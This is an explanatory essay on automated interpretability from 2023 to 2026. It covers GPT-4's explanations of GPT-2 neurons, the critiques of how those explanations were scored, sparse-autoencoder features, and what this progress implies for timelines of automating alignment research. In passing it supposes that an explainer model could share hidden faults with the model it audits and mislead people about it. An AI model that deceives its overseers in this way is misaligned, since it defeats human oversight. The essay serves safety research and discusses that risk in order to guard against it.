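# Progress of automated interpretability from 2023 to 2026 as evidence about automation timelines

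## The question and the concepts it rests on

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to explain the internal parts of other AI models. The subject model is the model being studied, and the explainer model writes the explanation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain every neuron of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, May 2023). Most of the explanations scored poorly. By 2026 language models were working as interpretability agents, which choose, run and interpret experiments on another model over several steps.

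In about three years, AI went from writing poor neuron explanations to running interpretability experiments. An automation timeline estimates when AI could carry out a substantial part of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend and checking that they do. Basing that estimate on the interpretability record requires two assumptions that are open to doubt. The first is that results from different years measure roughly the same ability, and the second is that the rest of alignment research also depends on that ability.

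### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, it computes long lists of numbers for each token. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is its value for a given token. A neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

A neuron is easy to interpret when it tracks one thing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron whose activation is high on the word "blue" and near zero otherwise. They also require that raising or lowering the activation by hand should push the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Without that intervention, a researcher has shown only that the activation correlates with the word.

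Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, neuron A might have an activation of 3 on tokens about baking, 3 on tokens about contract law and 0 on everything else. Someone who looked only at recipes would write "fires on baking" and miss the neuron's response to contract law.

The model can still distinguish the two topics by combining neuron A with other neurons. Suppose a neighbouring neuron B takes the value 3 on baking, −3 on contract law and 0 elsewhere. Adding A and B gives 6 on baking and 0 on law, while subtracting B from A gives 0 on baking and 6 on law. Each topic therefore has a clean signal along a combination of neurons, or a direction in the space of activations. A direction that stands for one concept is called a feature. Barez and colleagues define the word more broadly, to cover any geometric structure that predicts a concept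 and causally matters to it, since some concepts do not seem to lie along straight lines. In practice, many methods look for directions.

The usual explanation for why a network mixes concepts like this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions. Two neurons can represent two topics without interference, but a third topic would have to share those neurons, and its signal would leak into the others. With thousands of dimensions, a model can fit in many more directions that are almost perpendicular, one for each feature. This keeps the leakage small, but it also means that single neurons respond to many features. The hypothesis is well supported but unproven. If it is right, asking for a short description of a single neuron is often a mistake, however capable the explainer.

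Features and neurons also work together in circuits, which are sets of components that carry out one task inside a model. The baking feature might, for instance, feed a later component that makes "oven" a likelier next word. Knowing when a component fires does not show what it does in a circuit. OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 neuron work gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could help capitalize the next word or keep count of sentences. Its activations would look the same in both cases, and only an experiment on its downstream effects could distinguish them.

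### Why interpretability became an early test of automation

The plan to automate alignment research is older than the neuron explanations. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) proposed training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research themselves. The third proposal relied on the claim that alignment research is substantially easier to evaluate than to produce, so people could move from writing research to reviewing it. The same document listed interpretability among the areas in which OpenAI was underinvesting, which is odd given its later work on the subject.

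Less than nine months later, OpenAI presented the neuron explanations as part of that third pillar. Its stated long-term aim was for models to form, test and revise hypotheses as an interpretability researcher would. OpenAI therefore already saw the early work as a first step towards automated research, so comparing 2023's explanations with 2026's agents is consistent with the work's original purpose.

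Interpretability suited the purpose for several reasons. Networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters are too large for anyone to inspect by hand. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, who co-wrote the neuron work and was then co-leading alignment research at OpenAI, argued for automation on the grounds that a useful method has to work at the level of single neurons, so as not to miss details, and also cover the whole model. Experiments are also unusually clean, because researchers can record every activation exactly and change any of them at will, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Finally, a language model could grade the explanations. Leike called the score an imperfect proxy for whether a person would find an explanation good, but it let OpenAI test huge numbers of explanations without a human reader.

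The last advantage does not extend to alignment research as a whole. In the same interview, Leike said that the field has no ground truth to grade against and that its experts disagree about a great deal. Interpretability was a convenient place to start partly because it did not have this particular difficulty, which makes the rest of the field hard to automate.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", with automated interpretability as one way of checking that such a system was aligned. OpenAI gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning AI much smarter than humans. Leike told Filan that the automated researcher should be mostly finished about a year before that, if models had become capable enough by then. He also said that GPT-4 had not been very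 useful for the work.

### Three levels of research work

"Carrying alignment research" can mean very different things. In 2023 Leike sorted the work into two buckets: ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as implementing and running experiments, and everything else, such as deciding which experiments would advance interpretability. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sorts research by how people judge the results. In some areas a number goes up or it does not. In what he calls normal science, people argue over interpretations but can settle many of them with further experiments. In conceptual research they can only think and argue. Borrowing from both, one can separate three levels, shown here with neuron A:

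- **Execution.** Someone else has specified the experiment. "Set neuron A to zero on these thousand texts and record how the next-word predictions change."
- **Score improvement.** Someone else has defined the measure of success, and the AI finds its own way to raise it. "Find the description of neuron A that best predicts its activations."
- **Open judgement.** No score exists. The AI chooses the question and decides what the evidence supports. "Could this model be deceiving its users, and would anything we learn about neuron A bear on that?"

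AI companies report the most progress at the level of execution. By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and his essay *Alignment is not solved* described Claude as writing almost all the research code there and running standard workflows mostly on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still involved at least one human intervention.

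Even a well-specified task contains choices that nobody wrote down. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from another model. The AI has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Execution and judgement are therefore less clearly separated than they appear in the list above.

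Wen, Qiu and colleagues call problems with a score "outcome-gradable" in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents beat human researchers on one such problem in April 2026. People can bring more problems into this level by inventing good metrics, and *Alignment is not solved* names several parts of alignment where they have done so. Wen and colleagues therefore expect the bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. But deciding whether a metric captures what one cares about itself requires open judgement, so a human (or a much better AI) still has to do it.

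The hardest tasks at the level of open judgement are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is judging how well a proxy, such as an honesty test or a reading of a model's activations, predicts what the model would do when the stakes are real. Another is combining evidence whose errors are correlated. Ten experiments that share a mistaken assumption can look like overwhelming support while providing little more evidence than one. OpenAI found in 2026 that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its research agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

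Open judgement matters because any work left to humans limits the gain from automating the rest. If AI takes over a share *p* of researchers' working time at negligible cost, and the researchers spend all their time on what remains, their output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). That is 10 times at 90%, 100 times at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%. Leike told Filan that he wanted 99% or 99.9% of tasks automated for this reason. If open judgement takes 5% of the time and stays with humans, automating the other levels can multiply output by at most 20. That would fall short of the 2023 ambition but would still be substantial.

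Leike's 2026 essay relies on a similar argument. He writes that decisions of taste take up only a very small part of his team's time, and that models could make up for poor taste by trying many things, filtering the findings and replicating the interesting ones. Bowkis and colleagues are much less comfortable with this. They argue that scientists usually correct mistakes when later work that builds on them fails, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake. They seem right about this, because the formula measures how much research is produced, not whether it is correct. Carlsmith's view is somewhere in between. He is fairly optimistic about automating research that experiments can check, and worries most about conceptual research.

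Most interpretability work is of the kind that worries Carlsmith less, because experiments can check it. If an agent misinterprets a neuron, another researcher can intervene on the neuron and discover the mistake. An agent that evaluates such experiments well has shown some judgement, but that judgement is easier to check than a verdict on whether a model is safe.

### What a series of results must hold fixed

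Rising scores from 2023 to 2026 measure progress in AI only if they rose because the AI doing the work changed. To show this, at least the task, the subject, the scoring method and the comparison group have to stay the same.

The task is defined partly by how much effort the AI may spend on it. OpenAI raised its 2023 scores without a better model by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and then revise its explanations using the neuron's activations. A later study that allowed more rounds of revision would appear to have a better explainer even if it used the same one.

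Scores depend just as much on the subject. OpenAI's technique worked worse on larger subject models, and changing the subject model's activation function (the simple mathematical rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) improved the scores. The invented neuron shows how large the effect can be. In a text where a quarter of the tokens concern baking, a quarter concern contract law and half concern neither, the explanation "baking" predicts a high activation on the first group and zero elsewhere. If the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation, this explanation scores about 0.58 for neuron A and 1 for the baking direction, A plus B, even though the explainer is the same. Researchers moved from neurons to features after 2023, so a jump in scores across that change could come from the easier subject, better explainers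 or both.

Scoring methods can disagree badly about the same explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested explanations for the top 0.6% of neurons, which GPT-4's own assessment had rated as well explained. About a third of the activations that the explanations predicted did not occur (a precision of 0.64), and half of the real activations were not predicted (a recall of 0.50). Interventions on the neurons found no evidence that they played the causal role the explanations suggested. A trend therefore can't be measured by comparing early scores from one of these tests with later scores from another.

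The meaning of "better than humans" depends on the comparison group, which differs between studies. For the 2023 neuron work, Bills and colleagues collected human explanations from contractors. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with two members of their own team, who spent seven days tuning existing methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used one-shot ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Because these groups did different jobs under different limits, an AI that lost to the contractors and later beat the 28 researchers would not have advanced along a single scale.

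The cleanest way to compare explainers of different strength is to give them the same parts of the same subject model and grade them the same way. OpenAI did something close to this in 2023 and found that the average score rose with the explainer's capability, though GPT-4 still explained neurons worse than humans did. This trend is real, but it covers only models available in spring 2023 and only the explanation of neurons.

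## 2023: GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote an explanation and then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation alone, and a program compared the predictions with the real activations. People had chosen the texts, the prompts and the scoring rule in advance. GPT-4 did more work than anyone would have done by hand, but it did not decide what to study or which results to believe.

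### How GPT-4 explained and graded a neuron

OpenAI first collected texts on which each neuron fires. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023), it ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model, recorded every neuron's activation on every token, and picked the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, instead gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. OpenAI then gave GPT-4 a few worked examples of the task, followed by the chosen excerpts as a list of tokens with their activations. GPT-4 answered with a short phrase such as "days of the week".

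In the second step, GPT-4 acted as the simulator, which predicts a neuron's activations from the explanation. OpenAI gave it the explanation and new excerpts without their activations. For each token, GPT-4 assigned probabilities to the values from 0 to 10, and OpenAI used the probability-weighted average as the prediction. If GPT-4 assigned 50% each to 8 and 10, for example, the prediction would be 9.

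The third step produced the simulation score, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between real and predicted activations:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens in the test.

Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only when "don't" or "can't" comes just before it. Leo Gao of OpenAI found a neuron much like this in GPT-2 XL during the project. The numbers below are invented.

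| Token | We | don't | stop | at | every | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2, and the predictions from "the word 'stop'" average 3. Multiplying the two deviations from those averages at each token and adding the products gives 54. The squared deviations add up to 80 for the real activations and 108 for the predictions, so the score is 54/√(80 × 108), or 0.58. The narrower explanation scores 72/√(80 × 67.5), or 0.98. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number would leave both scores unchanged, so predictions with the right pattern but the wrong strength still get full credit.

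If the last word of the sentence were "corner" instead of "stop", the broad explanation would also score 0.98. It would be just as wrong about the neuron, but the text would no longer contain a case that exposes the error.

This matters because OpenAI scored each neuron on ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. It included the strong excerpts because most neurons activate rarely, so a purely random sample would often contain almost nothing to predict. But for the invented neuron, nearly all the strong excerpts would contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", and the random ones would seldom contain "stop".

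A correlation also leaves out whether the simulator's errors make any difference to the subject model. Bills and colleagues had a second measure for that, the ablation score. It requires running GPT-2 on a text x in three ways: normally, with neuron n forced to take the simulator's predictions s(x), and with the neuron held at its average activation μ. The score is

1 − E[ JSD( m(x, n = s(x)), m(x) ) ] / E[ JSD( m(x, n = μ), m(x) ) ]

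where m(x) stands for GPT-2's probabilities for the next token at each position and E for an average over texts. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical; here it is averaged over positions. If holding the neuron at its average shifts GPT-2's output by 0.04, and using the predictions shifts it by 0.03, the score is 1 − 0.03/0.04, or 0.25. A score of 1 means that GPT-2 behaves as if nothing had happened. A score of 0 means that the explanation is no more useful than a constant.

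Atkinson and Feucht describe the ablation score as the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute. OpenAI found the correlation a reasonable proxy and used it for most of its results. It also checked that people preferred higher-scoring explanations, which guards against GPT-4 writing phrases that another copy of GPT-4 can decode but a person cannot.

### What the scores came to

The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reused OpenAI's data. OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons at 0.8 or higher, about 0.3% of the total. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Jing Huang and colleagues), which later tested these explanations, counted about 1,700, or 0.6%. On either count, fewer than one neuron in 150 had an explanation that accounted for most of its strongest activations,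 according to GPT-4's own scoring. The best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers, and scores fell with depth.

OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, but it did find some that were. One fires on "had" in hypothetical contexts, another where a sequence breaks its pattern (1, 2, 3, 5), and another on phrases of certainty or confidence. People noticed these neurons among the candidates the pipeline supplied. The project's list of contributions credits many of the finds to named researchers, who in some cases looked for neurons that a simple table of average activations per token could not account for.

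The human contractors OpenAI used as a baseline scored higher than GPT-4 but still poorly in absolute terms, and OpenAI's announcement did not quantify the gap. (Explainers that researchers later trained for the task did better than a human expert.) The humans' low scores suggest that much of the difficulty came from the neurons themselves, many of them polysemantic, rather than from GPT-4's ability to write explanations. The simulator probably also lowered the scores somewhat, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 was worse than people at predicting activations from an explanation.

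The average of 0.15 therefore depends on the neuron, the explainer, the simulator and the test texts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) separated some of these factors by revisiting 400 of OpenAI's neurons and keeping GPT-4's explanations and the test texts fixed.

| Source of the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reading GPT-4's explanations | 0.125 |
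| GPT-4, reading the same explanations | 0.160 |
| Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers, reading the same explanations | 0.197 |
| Jev, reading explanations that belong to other neurons | 0.017 |
| A rule that predicts activity on every token of the five top-activating texts and on no others | 0.227 |

The rule in the last row uses no explanation, yet it scores higher than GPT-4. The comparison is unfair because the rule relies on knowing which five texts are the strong ones, and GPT-4 did not have that information. Chen also devised the rule after seeing the data. But the result shows how much of the score can come from telling active texts from inactive ones, without any skill at finding the right word inside them. A predictor that knew only the average activation of each text would score 0.288.

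Chen's comparison with shuffled explanations is more favourable to OpenAI. Jev's score fell almost to zero when it was given the wrong neuron's explanation, so GPT-4's explanations contain information about the neurons they describe. It is harder to tell how much, because the same explanations score from 0.125 to 0.197 depending on the simulator.

### Better explainers and larger subjects

OpenAI's most relevant finding for automation timelines in 2023 was that explanations scored higher when a more capable model wrote them. If scores rise with general capability, better models will produce better explanations without any new ideas. But the scores rose slowly, and a small replication makes the trend look less secure.

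Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to explain neurons drawn at random from every layer of GPT-2 XL. They simulated the neurons with a GPT-3.5 model, because OpenAI's public API did not provide the token probabilities needed for simulation with GPT-4. With OpenAI's original prompt, GPT-3.5's explanations scored an average of 0.096 and GPT-4's scored 0.121, which agrees with OpenAI's trend. With a simpler prompt, which showed the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with high activations, GPT-3.5's average rose to 0.125, while GPT-4's barely changed, at 0.124.

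So changing the prompt's layout helped as much as switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Human ratings showed a similar pattern. Five of the researchers rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-3.5's average rose from 3.49 with the original prompt to 4.31 with the simpler one, while GPT-4's rose only from 4.37 to 4.40. The original prompt interrupted the text with a number after every token, which seems to have hurt GPT-3.5's performance. GPT-4 did have an advantage, but it may have come mostly from processing an awkward prompt better.

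This replication is limited because the GPT-3.5 simulator may have favoured explanations from a related GPT-3.5 model, and because scores were so low that a better explanation may not have scored noticeably higher. OpenAI also built 19 artificial "neuron puzzles" by hand, each an activation pattern with a known explanation. On these, GPT-4's explanations were closer to the truth than GPT-3.5's under every prompt, but again only slightly.

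OpenAI's announcement also didn't include a figure for how much the explanations improved when GPT-4 revised them using counterexamples. This process was the part of the project closest to human research, because GPT-4 proposed new test cases and revised its explanations based on the results, though people had specified each step.

By contrast, scores fell as OpenAI applied the method to larger subject models, and this trend was steeper. Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores as plummeting. OpenAI suggested that this happened because later layers are harder to explain. The drop is a problem whatever its cause, because the method was meant to check the largest models for signs of deception.

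The problem is worse if the explainer has to be smaller than the subject. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2, and nobody worried that it might mislead its users about GPT-2's neurons. In an audit of a frontier model, however, an equally capable explainer might have the same hidden faults as the model it explains. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* reported that OpenAI hoped to use smaller, trusted models as explainers instead. But the 2023 evidence suggests that this plan would have produced lower scores, because scores fell both when the explainer was weaker and when the subject was larger.

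### Choosing a better direction

Bills and colleagues raised the scores far more by changing what GPT-4 had to explain. They searched for a direction in a layer's activations that has a simple explanation, instead of using a single neuron, which may not have one. The activation of a direction v on a token is the weighted sum v · x, where x is the list of the layer's activations on that token and v is the list of weights. A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and all others 0.

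The search began with a random direction and alternated between two operations:

1. GPT-4 explained the current direction from its top-activating texts and simulated its activations, exactly as for a neuron.
2. The program held those predictions fixed and adjusted the weights in v to increase their correlation with the direction's real activations.

The second operation is ordinary gradient ascent. With the predictions held fixed, the correlation is a smooth function of v, so its gradient gives the change in weights that raises it fastest. The new direction has somewhat different top-activating texts, and GPT-4 then wrote a new explanation for them.

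The neurons in layer 10 scored 0.147 on average. The directions that the search found averaged 0.718 on the same kind of test, which mixes strongly activating and random texts. About 98.5% of the neurons scored lower than that. GPT-4 wrote the explanations in both cases. In Lee and colleagues' replication, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 under the original prompt raised the score by 0.025. The two gains are not strictly comparable because the simulators differed, but the gain from explaining directions instead of neurons was more than twenty times as large, which leaves little doubt that this change mattered more than the switch to GPT-4.

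A score of 0.718 shows that layer 10 contains some directions with simple descriptions, not that GPT-4 could explain most of the layer. The procedure fits the direction to the explanation as well as the explanation to the direction, so it can discard directions that are hard to describe, which is not possible when explaining a fixed set of neurons. The score does not measure how much of the layer's work the chosen directions cover or whether GPT-2 uses them. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a whole dictionary of directions without using an explainer, soon offered a more systematic way to choose what to explain.

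The jump from 0.147 to 0.718 owed nothing to a more capable explainer, and the idea behind it came from a person, Leo Gao.

### Testing the best explanations

In September 2023 Huang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested 300 explanations sampled from those that should have been the most reliable, with simulation scores of at least 0.8. In what they called the observational mode, they checked whether each neuron fires on everything its explanation covers and on nothing else.

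The test uses two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. If the neuron doesn't activate on one of them, the explanation's prediction is false. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for places where the neuron activated, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. Checking by hand, the researchers found more than 95% of the sentences valid.

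The errors behind the low precision (0.64) and recall (0.50) were often obvious. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. A "years" neuron fired on 1959 but not on 2003. The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. Within the sample, neurons with higher simulation scores did not have more accurate explanations (correlation −0.1), but all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship would be hard to detect in such a narrow range.

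An explanation can score above 0.8 and still be wrong this often because the test texts may not include the cases it gets wrong, which was also the problem in the "don't stop" example. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation's predictions are false, but its score drops only if "2001" appears in the test texts. If "2001" occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the explanation can get a perfect score.

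The test was stricter than OpenAI's own standard in one respect. It counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had claimed only that a high-scoring explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Some of the missing recall may therefore consist of weak activations that OpenAI had not claimed to explain. This does not account for the precision figure, because a neuron that does not fire on the word "Thursday" is not a days-of-the-week neuron.

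The intervention mode tests whether GPT-2 uses the neuron as the explanation suggests. The researchers give GPT-2 the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, GPT-2 should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron did not matter to the task, at least not on its own.

Huang and colleagues ran such swaps for explanations about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total. The tasks included converting units, comparing numbers, choosing a verb tense and naming capitals. Because a single neuron might have little effect alone, they swapped groups ranging from the top-ranked 1% of a layer to the whole layer. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's explanation scores, at random, and by how well each neuron's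 activation tracked the relevant words in the test inputs.

GPT-4's ranking did about as well as the random one on most tasks, so its explanations were mostly no better than random choice for deciding which neurons to edit. Explanations about numbers were the exception. They beat random choice but did much worse than the ranking by activation.

The neurons themselves are partly responsible for this. The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron altered GPT-2's behaviour in the expected way, and no explainer could have written a causally accurate label for a neuron that has no effect by itself. But the ranking by activation chose from the same neurons and did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on that ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Useful groups of neurons therefore existed, but GPT-4's explanations did not pick them out. The comparison somewhat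 favours the activation ranking, because it used the test inputs themselves, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from other texts.

Huang and colleagues also doubted that English was suitable for explaining neurons. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings, Italian food in general, or both. The pipeline had no way to clarify such phrases. They suggested that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better.

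### What OpenAI had conceded

OpenAI had anticipated much of this. In its May announcement, it warned that the method described behaviour but not the mechanisms behind it, so even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. According to the project's list of contributions, Gao had noticed that the explanations were too broad. Huang and colleagues also thank William Saunders and Henk Tillman, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, for discussing the evaluation framework with them. But OpenAI's announcement did not prepare readers for how large the problem was even among the best explanations, on ordinary sentences.

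In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made a fuller concession in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their co-authors Tillman, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever and Jeffrey Wu had all worked on the neuron explanations. They wrote that the 2023 score depends disproportionately on recall. In their example, an explanation covering every "stop" had scored highly for the "don't stop" neuron. They expected this kind of failure to become more severe as researchers moved to features that fire more rarely and more specifically.

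The concession addresses the precision that Huang and colleagues measured, since overly broad explanations lower precision, but it doesn't address the recall of 0.50. That recall means the neurons also fired in many places that the explanations left out, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons whose explanations were based on the five texts that activated them most strongly. Choosing better test texts would reveal these omissions, but the explanations would still be incomplete.

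Even the half that OpenAI conceded was hard to fix. Measuring precision means running the simulator on many more texts, which Gao and colleagues called extremely expensive with GPT-4. They used a cheaper method that describes a feature as a set of word patterns with wildcards. These patterns are close to the formal notation that Huang and colleagues had recommended, but much less expressive than English. The bias remained in October 2026, when *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared automated descriptions of features with exact text patterns. About half of the descriptions were essentially perfect, and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

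## 2023 to 2024: labelling the features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express another model's activations as a sum of a few features, chosen from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions. From September 2023, researchers applied OpenAI's method of generating and scoring explanations to these features instead of to neurons. Scores rose, mostly because features are easier to describe than neurons and partly because the explainers improved.

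### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of the network, the encoder, takes the list x of a layer's activations on one token and computes an activation for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the following loss, averaged over millions or billions of tokens:

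L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any token. Researchers choose the penalty's weight λ. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

Neurons A and B from the earlier example take the values (3, 3) on baking and (3, −3) on contract law. Suppose they also take the values (4, 0) on chess. A dictionary for these two neurons needs three directions: (0.71, 0.71) for baking, (0.71, −0.71) for law and (1, 0) for chess. With λ = 0.1, the autoencoder could describe a chess token in several ways:

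| Active features | Squared error | Total activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Baking at 2.83 and law at 2.83 | 0 | 5.66 | 0.57 |
| None | 16 | 0 | 16.00 |

The first two descriptions are equally accurate, but the second treats a game of chess as a mixture of baking and contract law. Only the penalty gives the first a lower loss. The penalty also makes chess slightly too weak, because the loss is lowest with chess at 3.95. If λ were 8 or more, the loss would be lowest with chess at zero.

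An explainer that saw only neuron A's top texts would write "chess". That label would be wrong for most of the neuron's activity but correct for the chess feature at every level of activation, which is the main reason to expect better labels for features. But the loss contains nothing about words or meanings, so training does not guarantee that a feature has a short description. OpenAI's 2023 search for explainable directions, by contrast, fitted each direction to an explanation.

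### The dictionaries of 2023

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and kept OpenAI's scoring method almost unchanged. GPT-4 still wrote the labels, but GPT-3.5 made the predictions.

The researchers compared 150 features with equal numbers of directions from other methods, including single dimensions of the layer, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The features scored higher on average, but individual scores varied widely. Among the first five features of one dictionary, the label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is lower than an uninformative label would score.

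The advantage also shrank in later layers and had almost vanished by the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that features in late layers are often best explained by their effect on the model's output, which GPT-4 was not given.

In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a more thorough comparison on a much smaller language model, with one layer and 512 neurons. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and concentrated on one with 4,096. They trusted no metric more than human judgement, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave scores out of 14 to 412 samples from different levels of activation. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

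Anthropic's Claude 2 then labelled features and neurons on a larger scale. For each one it received 49 examples, including weak activations, random texts, and texts where the tokens that most activate the feature appeared in other contexts. OpenAI's test in the spring had lacked this last kind of example, which can expose a label that is too broad. Claude predicted activations considerably better for features than for neurons. In a second test, it used the label to judge whether the feature or neuron makes a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

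Bricken and colleagues, like OpenAI, had oversampled texts on which the feature fires. In their appendix, they report that many features' scores fell close to zero when they weighted the examples to match how often each kind occurs in real text. Features fire so rarely that even at a low false-alarm rate, false alarms outnumber correct predictions. The same problem reappeared in a more damaging form in 2025.

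### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's next dictionaries came from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the smallest, 2% of features were "dead", meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million live features.

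There were too many features to label by hand. Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, rated how well a proposed interpretation matched the texts that activated a feature. For four features with fairly simple interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, it rated the texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the interpretation.

People still did the more thorough investigation. They found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code, and tested whether it only detected typos. It did not fire on typos in English prose, but it did fire on division by zero and on similar bugs in other programming languages. When they artificially raised its activation on correct code, Claude produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. A label based on the texts that activated the feature most strongly would have been one of several hypotheses, and the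 researchers used these experiments to decide between them.

Ratings for weaker activations were lower. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique by a researcher whose team had built similar autoencoders, argued that "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" was a misleading name. The researcher estimated from Anthropic's graph that the name fits less than 10% of the feature's activations, and that most occur on text unrelated to the bridge.

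This objection to the label is fair, but its importance depends on how the feature is used. The label is accurate for strong activations, which affect the model's output most. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a feature for Arabic script. When the feature was barely active, 25% of the tokens were Arabic, compared with 98% when it was strongly active. The inaccuracy at weak activations matters little for steering a model by forcing a feature up. The critic's example of a use that would fail was an alarm that shuts an AI down when its "code error" feature fires. A low threshold would give constant false alarms, and a high one would miss real errors.

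### A pipeline for labelling and scoring

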